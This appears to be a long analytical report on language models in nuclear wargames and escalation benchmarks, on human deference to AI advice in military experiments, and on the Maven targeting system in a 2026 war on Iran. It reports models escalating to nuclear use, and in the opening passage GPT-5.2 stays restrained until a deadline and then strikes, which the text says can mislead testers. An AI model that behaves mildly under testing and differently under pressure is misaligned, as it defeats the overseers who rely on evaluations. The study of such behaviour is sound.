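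In one of the deadline games, the side that held more territory after 15 turns would get mining permits for rare-earth minerals. GPT-5.2, which was behind Claude on the last turn, reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's final threats as a bluff because GPT-5.2 had shown restraint earlier. A model that behaves mildly until a deadline approaches can mislead its own side's testers as well as an opponent.

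Payne suggests that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 very reluctant to escalate, but that it can still do so under enough pressure. This is plausible, and the results from GPT-4-Base give it some support, but Payne accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

### Did the models escalate, or did the game?

Payne did not run each scenario with and without a deadline. The games without a deadline were about alliances and rising powers. Apart from the mining race, the deadline games involved an armed stand-off, a feared first strike and a threat to the regime's survival. According to one briefing, success "requires decisive nuclear action". The rise from 175 to 900 therefore cannot be attributed to time pressure alone, because the deadline games also had higher stakes and more warlike instructions, as Payne partly acknowledges. The mining game is better evidence for the effect of time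 pressure, since losing it did not mean national destruction, but its winner-takes-all rule may have mattered as much as its deadline.

The scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Under this rule, a side that conceded would almost always lose territory. Payne calls the models' failure to use any concession "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but the scoring makes it less puzzling, along with the finding that opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. Human players might have conceded anyway, out of fear or revulsion, but the study did not include any.

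The rules cannot explain the differences between models, because every model played under the same ones. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. When Claude played Gemini there, the game escalated to threats against cities and ended after 16 turns. These are single games, but the difference between them is hard to attribute to the scoring.

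League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, make a stronger case for the game's influence. They had AI players handle a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war, and did so again after Red received additional tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then instructed Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

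League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they don't claim to know whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. But in their own game, the models could choose moves freely in every version, and the violence came with the new goal. League and Dawson are responding to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame the models' training text, saying it contains a great deal about coercion and deterrence and relatively little about de-escalation. Rivera and colleagues suggested much the same in 2024. Goals and training text are compatible explanations, since training may determine how a model pursues a goal that someone else has set. But whoever writes the goal has a great deal of influence if changing one sentence of it can turn a peaceful game into a nuclear one.

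### One set of questions for eight models

A long game produces rich behaviour but few results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead asked a very large number of short questions. The benchmark comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. Two specialists in international security wrote 151 scenarios. 76 concern how far to escalate a crisis, and the other 75 are divided equally between arms control, action against another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons.

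The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 questions by varying the countries involved and adding sentences to the text. Eight models each answered every question five times in the role of an adviser, giving about 380,000 answers. Questions about escalation had five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force.

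The share of escalation answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu AI's GLM, with GPT-5.2 at 15%. Baidu and Zhipu AI are both Chinese, so the developer's country does not explain the pattern. Nearly all the nuclear answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

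GPT-5.2 also played in Payne's tournament. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 escalation answers in the benchmark, but reached nuclear use in every tournament game with a deadline. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons and a question offers only one. Even so, a difference this large suggests that a model's answer to a single question gives an army little idea of how the model will behave twenty turns into a losing fight.

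How much the model matters also depends on the subject. On escalation, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed by more than chance would explain, but no pair did on building nuclear weapons, because at least 99% of every model's answers advised against it. Models that showed restraint on one subject did not necessarily show it on another. Claude was among the less forceful models on escalation, yet it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

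Multiple-choice answers may not show what a model would really advise, so Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. In all 14 arms-control answers, they proposed cooperation with conditions attached. At least one of two reviewers could match most of the alternatives they proposed to what the same model usually chose. The fixed options therefore seem adequate for escalation, but the arms-control results probably make the models look more opposed to agreements than they are.

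### Changing the country, the wording or nothing

Jensen and colleagues used scenarios that were identical except for which of nine nuclear-armed states was making the decision. On average, the eight models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. The rate was about 17% for both Russia and France, and China's 12% was slightly below Britain's 14%, so the order doesn't follow a simple division between the West and its rivals.

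Some of this variation may be sound advice, because countries' nuclear policies differ. Pakistan's policy is to threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. In a sample of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned this pledge. But the benchmark cannot distinguish good strategic judgement from a stereotype of North Korea, because it has no answer key and no human experts answered the same questions.

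Adding pressure to the wording had less effect. In one version of each escalation scenario, the researchers added a sentence saying that the state's survival was at stake and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. These sentences increased the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no statistically significant change. A version that mentioned a tactical strike instead had a clear effect, of about 5 points, only on DeepSeek.

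All of these questions were in English. Language may also affect the answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. One question in the paper is whether cultural associations in Japanese text could strengthen a model's restraint. If language does have this effect, two allied governments could get different advice from the same model on the same crisis because their officers speak different languages.

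Models often answer the same question differently when asked again. They gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of escalation questions, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some of its five answers and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11%, the answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all. The researchers shuffled the options each time, which may explain some of the inconsistency, although models showed only a mild preference for particular positions on escalation questions.

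Models that recommend nuclear options equally often can differ in how predictably they do so. Suppose two models each recommend a nuclear option in a fifth of their answers. The first does so every time in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest, while the second has a one-in-five chance of doing so in any scenario. An operator can learn when to expect nuclear advice from the first model, but an officer who consults the second once cannot predict whether it will give such advice. DeepSeek is closer to the second model, since 78% of its nuclear answers came from questions on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. A consistent model is not necessarily safe, however. Gemini was the most consistent but also recommended actual nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

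An operator can make a model's answers more repeatable by reducing the randomness in its output, or can ask several times and compare the answers, but neither improves the advice. Asking several times would at least show the officer when the answers are inconsistent, which a single fluent recommendation does not reveal.

### How much the model matters by comparison

Both recent studies allow a rough version of the comparison test, alongside the effects of changing other things.

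| What changes | Measure | Lowest | Highest | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Answers choosing a nuclear option | 8% (ERNIE) | 23% (GLM) | Jensen and colleagues |
| Country advised | Answers choosing a nuclear option | 10% (United States) | 31% (North Korea) | Jensen and colleagues |
| Wording, for the most sensitive model | Answers choosing a nuclear option | 16% (DeepSeek, no added sentences) | 24% (DeepSeek, strategic strike mentioned) | Jensen and colleagues |
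| Nothing (repeated question) | Questions with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers | 13% (Gemini) | 42% (DeepSeek) | Jensen and colleagues |
| Model | Results reaching the level of tactical nuclear use | 64% (GPT-5.2) | 86% (Claude) | Payne |
| Deadline and scenario, for GPT-5.2 | Results reaching the level of tactical nuclear use | 17% (open-ended) | 100% (deadline) | Payne |

In the benchmark, changing the country moves the average by about 22 points, and changing the model moves it by about 15. The country has the larger effect largely because of North Korea. In a simple average over the other eight countries, GLM and ERNIE still differ by 13 points, while the countries differ from one another by at most about 10. Whether the model or the country matters more therefore depends on which countries one expects to use AI advisers.

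The averages also hide how strongly the two affect each other. Claude and GLM, two of the most contrasting models, gave nuclear answers at these rates:

| | Claude | GLM | Effect of changing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.2% | 12.6% | 4.4 points |
| North Korea | 13.8% | 55.0% | 41.2 points |
| Effect of changing the country | 5.6 points | 42.4 points | |

The two models differ little when they advise the United States but greatly when they advise North Korea, the same pattern as in the invented example of a cautious and an aggressive user. On average, changing the model shifts the rate by 23 points and changing the country shifts it by 24, so neither is clearly more important. A test with only the United States as decision-maker would have shown almost none of the difference between the models.

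Payne's results with deadlines show something similar. The median peaks of Claude and GPT-5.2 were about 675 points apart on the ladder in open-ended games, but only about 50 apart in games with a deadline. The ladder's numbers are arbitrary, so the exact distances mean little, but the deadline games alone would have made the two models look much alike.

These results count against the strict tool view, although the models differ greatly on some questions and not at all on others. They also differ only in how often they give a fairly rare kind of advice. Even with GLM and ERNIE, more than two thirds of escalation questions would on average get a non-nuclear answer from both. Replacing one with the other would usually not change whether a single piece of advice was nuclear, but it could matter a great deal over many crises or governments.

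### From simulated decisions to real ones

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If they do, a model can influence the outcome only through the officials who read its advice, and none of these simulations includes such officials. They might reject a nuclear recommendation at once, or the recommendation might make a conventional attack look moderate by comparison.

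A higher rate of nuclear threats is also not necessarily a worse result, because a threat can deter an attack and experts disagree about when to make one. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) therefore warns against reading the benchmark as a ranking of which models are best suited to nuclear advice. Inconsistency is easier to criticise, since contradictory answers to the same question cannot all be the best advice.

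Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame run with language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. One concern is that a model's words may determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the game. This applies to the simulation by Rivera and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 described the consequences, but much less to Payne's, in which fixed rules decided them. Matlin does support using wargames to expose failures in AI systems that influence decisions. A game doesn't need to resemble a real crisis closely to serve that purpose. For example, GPT-5.2's change of behaviour under deadlines is worth knowing about even if no real dispute over mining permits ever leads to war.

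The models in both 2026 studies were released before the middle of that year. Jensen and colleagues collected their answers between July and October 2026, but from versions that were at least several months old. Their percentages are a poor guide to newer models because behaviour can change sharply between versions. For example, GPT-4's average escalation score was about half that of GPT-3.5. A military system would also add its own instructions, documents and tools to the model, so an army would need to test the complete system and retest it whenever the developer updated the model.

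## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

A model that recommends a nuclear threat has no effect unless someone acts on the recommendation. According to Payne, nobody proposes that language models should make nuclear decisions, but armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support. In these roles, a model's effect depends on how often its advice differs from what people would have done without it, and on how often they then follow it. In the benchmark of nuclear questions, the model that chose nuclear options most often did so 15 percentage points more often than the model that chose them least. If officials would never choose a nuclear option unprompted and would follow such advice one time in ten, replacing one of these models with the other would change how often they chose a nuclear option by only 1.5 percentage points.

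People can follow a machine too readily or not readily enough, and both mistakes have cost lives. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 involving Patriot air-defence missiles, which killed three people. Failures in automatic tracking and identification contributed, as did an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite mistake, made when the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

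Such cases don't show how common each mistake is, but experiments can.

### The aircraft identification task

Both papers use the same task. Participants see a picture of an aircraft and decide whether it belongs to their own country's forces or an adversary's, based on the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They first complete five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds. In the first five timed rounds, enough of the aircraft is visible to work out the answer. The last five are harder, and the picture may completely hide one of the three features.

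After participants give their first answer, they receive a message in which a supposed teammate, either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", identifies the aircraft as friendly or enemy. The message also describes the teammate as having completed extensive testing and training or as still going through it. Participants then see their first answer again and can keep it or change it. The researchers randomize the source of the advice, the description of the teammate and whether the advice is correct. In about one in nine rounds, participants receive no advice and their first answer stands.

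The researchers wrote the advice and varied only its label, which isolates the effect of believing that advice comes from a machine. Because no AI takes part, the task cannot show how people would respond to a particular model.

Horowitz and Kahn gave the task to 9,000 adults in 2022, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People changed their answer after 23% of the advice they received. They did so most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, but when the source was still in testing, they did so more often for an AI than for a human. People with a perfect practice score changed their answer after 18% of AI advice, while those who got every practice round wrong did so after more than 25%.

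Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that how often people changed an answer after AI advice varied with their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% at the top of the index. Horowitz and Kahn compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

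The top of the curve is based on only the 25 participants who answered both questions about AI correctly. The advice was as likely to be right as wrong, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. A low rate could mean that people resisted bad advice or that they ignored good advice. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to any well-tested adviser.

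### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, which trains many of the US Army's officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with any AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
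| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with any AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer after advice from AI / a human | 6.5% / 6.1% | 12.1% / 11.1% |
| Changed answer after advice from a well-tested source / one still in testing | 8.5% / 4.6% | 11.7% / 11.4% |

The first two rows describe the same behaviour with different denominators. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds, or 3.9%, but in about half of those 516 rounds the advice was right, so this mistake was impossible. The regression leaves those rounds out, which roughly doubles both rates. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and trust in AI. Its rates of 8.3% and 18.2% are therefore better estimates of how often people follow a machine's advice when it is wrong.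 The cadets' 8.3% is uncertain because they made so few errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 12.1%.

Kahn and colleagues call the failure to follow correct advice algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. That conclusion is weakly supported. The total of 516 rounds is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the cadet already agreed with the advice. The advice would have been correct in roughly 258 of those rounds, and the paper counts 229, or nearly nine in ten, as aversion. Yet cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, so in many of the 229 they had probably answered correctly at the start and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own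 answer. The figure of about 45% is therefore not a refusal rate, and the true rate may be much lower.

The AI label itself made little difference. Advice from an "AI" moved each group by a point or less more than the same advice from a "human", and neither gap was statistically significant. (The paper's summary table gives overall rates of changing an answer about twice as high as those above, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but there too the cadets changed theirs much less.)

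The description of the source did influence the cadets. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a source described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while the matched public hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues read this as well-calibrated trust, and it would be sensible outside the laboratory. In the experiment, though, chance decided when the advice was correct, so the well-tested source was right no more often than the other, and the cadets had no way of knowing that. Real officers also often rely on a developer or an operator to tell them how good a system is, so whoever writes that description can influence their decisions.

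It is less clear why the cadets followed bad advice less often. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military decision-making, and Kahn and colleagues suspect that this training helped, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, but the gap remains after adjusting for practice scores. The regression doesn't adjust for nationality or for the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots came into wide use. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft takes no technical knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. Their first point is convincing, but the second is much less so. Repeating the task with today's public, or with cadets before and after an AI course, would be an inexpensive way to test whether timing or training explains the gap.

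The participants were also students, who spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey for a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks. The experiment covers only one form of automation bias, acting on a wrong recommendation. The other is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, which could be more dangerous for a radar crew that has come to rely on an automatic warning. Kahn and colleagues could not test this second form because a round without advice ended with the participant's first answer.

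### A thousand decisions

How much these rates matter depends on how often the machine is wrong. In the following example, the rates of following wrong advice come from the study, and everything else is illustrative. People make 1,000 identifications and would get 200 wrong without the machine. The machine is equally likely to be wrong on cases that people find easy and hard. When a person's first answer is wrong and the machine's is right, the person keeps the wrong answer half the time.

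| Errors in 1,000 decisions | Machine wrong 10% of the time, cadets' rate | Machine wrong 10% of the time, public's rate | Machine wrong 50% of the time, cadets' rate | Machine wrong 50% of the time, public's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added by following wrong advice | 8 | 18 | 42 | 91 |
| Left because people refused right advice | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Left because the machine made the same mistake | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
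| Total | 118 | 128 | 192 | 241 |

With the machine that is wrong 10% of the time, both groups make far fewer than the 200 errors they would make alone. If the public followed wrong advice only as often as the cadets do, they would make 10 fewer errors. Getting people to reject correct advice a quarter of the time instead of half would prevent 45. Training people only to distrust machines could therefore do more harm than good if it also made them reject more correct advice.

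When the machine is wrong half the time, the order reverses. Its advice slightly helps people who follow wrong advice as often as the cadets did, but leaves people who follow it as often as the public did worse off than with no advice.

The rates would probably change as the machine improved. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one of varying accuracy. A better machine would give bad advice less often, but people would be more likely to follow the bad advice it did give. Errors also differ in the harm they do, which a simple count doesn't measure. Mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy may kill its crew, while the opposite mistake may let a bomber through.

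### Decisions to shoot

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes an experiment, run with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, that resembles approving an attack more than identifying an aircraft from a picture does. The resulting paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system for military targeting. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

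Participants were more willing to approve a strike when human intelligence officers provided the information than when the software did, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This difference disappeared once participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

Shereshevsky uses this result against legal scholars who assume, often without evidence, that people will rubber-stamp a machine's targets. The challenge is fair, and the sample is large and military. But the experiment compares two sources of information, and shows that people held the machine to a higher standard than a human colleague. They could still be too ready to approve strikes based on either. An officer with a long queue of targets in an actual war may also take less care.

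Approving more recommendations is an improvement if the extra detail helps people see which ones are sound. If it merely reassures them, people will approve more bad targets as well. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally taxing explanations made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI.

In another experiment, AI advice had no detectable effect in either direction. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed video clips to 81 Australian officer cadets in 2024. Each cadet played a gunner protecting a patrol from 500 metres away, and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In each clip a stranger walked into view, carrying a weapon in some clips and a phone or camera in others. Some clips had no labels, while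 others had boxes and labels like those from image-recognition software, and the labels could be right or wrong.

Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the cadets decided correctly. What the stranger was carrying had a large effect in most clips. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes, and note that the cadets had been told the labels might be wrong. With 81 people watching 12 clips each, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of the labels.

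The Australian cadets could check the labels against what they saw. Kahn and colleagues likewise measured automation bias only in rounds where the picture contained enough information to catch the machine's mistake. A decision-support system is most useful when a person has no such check, for example when it picks a name out of millions of phone records. These experiments provide the least evidence about that situation, where an officer may have to judge the advice mainly by the system's reputation.

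### What senior officers say they would trust

Students may also differ from the people who will decide how armies use AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were aged 36 to 55, and the American military draws its generals and admirals from this group.

Each officer rated nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army uses in a large war against an equal opponent. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including purpose, precision, degree of human control, casualties and regulation. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature affects the ratings while the others also vary.

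Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when people kept some control over it. International regulation also raised their trust, even though they might be expected to see outside rules as a hindrance. One explanation Lushenko considers beforehand is that broad oversight spreads the blame if something goes wrong.

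These answers fit the cadets' behaviour in that both groups responded to claims about a system's quality. But the officers rated descriptions and never had to accept or reject a recommendation. They were also told how many civilians had died and how much the system had contributed to the mission, which nobody knows when deciding whether to rely on it. The title refers to the war room, where leaders debate strategy, yet the technology in the descriptions could be a drone making strikes. Lushenko argues that officers draw on similar considerations at every level of war. Even if they do, trusting a drone to strike precisely is different from trusting a system's judgement on whether an enemy is bluffing.

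### Advisers that can argue

The adviser in the aircraft task gives only one line of advice, whereas an officer using a language model can ask for its reasons, raise an objection and get a reply that addresses it. Conversation could make people more likely to follow both good and bad advice, and the Israeli finding that extra detail removed the reluctance to trust software is some evidence for this. It could also expose bad advice, since an officer who repeats a question may get contradictory answers.

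Military organisations have begun to put officers and live models in the same exercises. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes Frontlines of Rasputitsa, a wargame held in Norway in November 2025 to test whether people and language models can work together across all the tasks of running a wargame. The exercise is closer to real use than an experiment that only shows people a label on a screen, but its stated aim was to judge whether such teams are practical in wargaming, which is a broader question than how far officers defer to a model.

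In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from NATO countries played against ChatGPT, which acted as Russia. Its instructions required it to weigh strategic priorities, pressure from Russian institutions and the risk of escalation before each move. The model could influence the officials through the situations it created as their opponent.

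Researchers could measure a live model's influence as an adviser by having officers make a decision in a simulated crisis, then letting them revise it after talking with one of two models or a human staff officer, chosen at random. They should also vary how much time the officers have. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that leaders in a crisis sometimes need to slow a problem down so that people can think more calmly. An adviser that answers in seconds might remove that delay even when its advice is moderate.

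### Threats backed by a machine

A machine can also affect people's decisions without advising them, if an enemy has put it in charge of a weapon. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, start from the well-known problem that a nuclear power may not believe a nuclear threat against it, because carrying out the threat may be suicidal. They compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing the launch decision to a computer might make a nuclear threat believable in the same way.

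The idea has a partial precedent in the Soviet Union's semi-automatic system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker.

Schwartz and Horowitz asked 800 British adults in September 2023 to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. All of them read a vague Russian warning against using missiles or strike aircraft, then an explicit nuclear threat. In one version of the threat, President Putin would make the final decision, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected an attack. Participants who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the Putin version. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying the threat (20%, compared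 with 11% of the other group).

In that first survey, Schwartz and Horowitz stated outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, which probably enlarged the difference. They dropped this sentence in a second survey of about 1,060 adults and a third of 117 members of the British Parliament. They call the combined evidence that automation makes a threat more credible or effective "somewhat inconsistent". Making a threat explicit at all had a clearer effect. In the first survey, the share of people who thought nuclear use likely rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit threat.

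If the effect of automation is real, it gives governments a reason to hand over control to a machine, however good or bad its judgement is. A state could also gain from the system without ever using it, which would make the effect structural. Members of the public thought an automated system was more likely to launch by accident, but members of Parliament did not. Fear of an accident might discourage a leader from building such a system, but it could also make the threat more frightening.

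Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would often lack such proof, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that uncertainty could weaken the threat. To get the full advantage, a leader would have to convince an enemy that the system was running, and preferably that nobody could turn it off.

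## AI targeting systems in the war on Iran and in Gaza

The experiments gave each person one decision at a time, usually with advice that researchers had written. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American officers had a live system, Maven Smart System, and a list of thousands of targets. Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data analytics company Palantir took its place soon afterwards. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and has probably reached about 80,000 since.

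### From a video feed to a strike

Maven is mainly a decision-support system. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, operates it in the Iran war. Its users are the analysts and officers who look for targets and order strikes. It combines several kinds of AI that do different jobs. Suppose a drone films a truck carrying a missile launcher.

Maven puts the video on one map with satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and documents. Before Maven, analysts consulted separate systems, including printouts from terminals in different places. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly.

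Computer-vision models, which developers train to recognise objects in images, then find the truck and draw a yellow box around it on the analyst's screen. The analyst can confirm or reject the label.

A language model lets an officer ask questions in ordinary English, such as whether similar trucks have used the same road before, and request possible courses of action. At the start of the war, this model was Anthropic's Claude. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that handles satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer vision detections.

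A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or missile units that could hit the truck, and the officer can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer selects one and orders the strike from the same screen. Klare (2026) adds in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven can propose the direction of attack and the munition. After the strike, Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, so an officer could soon be shown the truck again if it survived.

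Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, says humans will always decide what to shoot and when. But by the time an officer approves a strike, the software has already influenced which objects analysts noticed, which courses of action appeared and which weapon ranked first.

Accounts of Claude's part in this conflict differ. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. Klare writes that Maven and Claude together can generate target lists and rank them by strategic importance. A source close to Anthropic, quoted in Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, said that Claude was used extensively in Iran but did not draw up target lists. Klare's account and the source's could both be true if other parts of Maven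 built the lists and Claude answered questions about them, but nobody outside the Pentagon and its contractors can check.

### What the productivity claims measure

Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, according to CSIS. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as the fastest rate of precision strikes in modern American history.

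A "target" here may be quite small. The Intercept (2026) quotes Cooper telling senators in May that American forces had used 13,629 munitions. If the target and munition counts cover roughly the same strikes, they used barely more than one munition per target on average, so a large base probably counted as many targets.

Officials and researchers have made several claims about how much Maven adds. One, about staff numbers, also appears in work by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

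| Claim | Who made it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people can do the work of 2,000 | An assessment of US Army exercises, cited by CSIS; also CSET | Staff needed in a targeting cell |
| Tenfold gain on the first day of the war | CSIS | Targets struck in 24 hours, compared with what was possible before Maven |
| Tenfold gain from computer vision and a further fivefold gain from language models | An anonymous official, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* | Speed of targeting |
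| Hours or days become seconds | Admiral Cooper | Time taken by unnamed processes |

The most concrete claim about AI targeting systems is that they reduce the staff needed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, reputedly the most efficient in American history, with a hundredth of the staff. But the 2003 cell was working in a war rather than an exercise, and sensors and networks improved over the next two decades, so some of the reduction would surely have come without AI.

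If the gain from language models multiplies the gain from computer vision, the combined gain is fiftyfold, but the official did not explain how either figure was calculated. CSIS's own tenfold figure is for the number of targets struck, which depends on the supply of aircraft and missiles as well as on software.

None of these figures shows whether the targets were the right ones. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no error rates. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. Those numbers are old and Maven has improved, and analysts are supposed to catch wrong labels before they lead to a strike. Still, the data show that a large gain in speed can come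 with a loss of accuracy that people then have to correct.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the collecting, an analyst could think about each target for 33 times as long, or handle 33 times as many targets with no more thought about each than before. Commanders decide how to use the extra time. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), thinks armed forces are using these systems primarily to generate as many high-value targets as possible.

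### The time available for review

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many officers can work at once, so this interval is not the time spent on each target. Giving each target 30 minutes would take 500 hours of work, or about 21 officers on duty round the clock, which means 63 people working eight-hour shifts. The average over the first 38 days was much lower, at about 342 targets a day.

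| Review time for each target | Officers on duty at 1,000 targets a day | Officers on duty at 342 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 30 minutes | 20.8 | 7.1 |
| 2 hours | 83.3 | 28.5 |

A headquarters the size of Central Command has enough staff for any of these, but they become difficult if it is also trying to cut staff. If a cell of 20 people handled all 1,000 targets in a day and nobody slept, each target would get 29 minutes of one person's time to cover finding it, checking it, choosing a weapon and assessing the damage. On twelve-hour shifts, each would get 14 minutes. No source claims that so small a cell ran the Iran campaign, but the comparison with 2,000 people is an argument for using smaller cells.

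Analysts could also have done much of the review for the first day earlier. In a letter, US Senator Kaine (2026) refers to "preselected lists" of verified targets for the initial strikes, and the administration had planned the war for weeks. Ten analysts working eight hours a day for 20 days would have had 1,600 hours, or more than an hour and a half for each of 1,000 targets. Analysts have much less time to review targets that turn up during the fighting, like the missile truck, and the lists that Maven rebuilds after each round of strikes.

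How long officers actually spent on review is not public. RUSI calls the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear, and Feldstein describes the time for review as "exceedingly small". In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). These judgements are informed, but none includes a measurement.

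### The school in Minab

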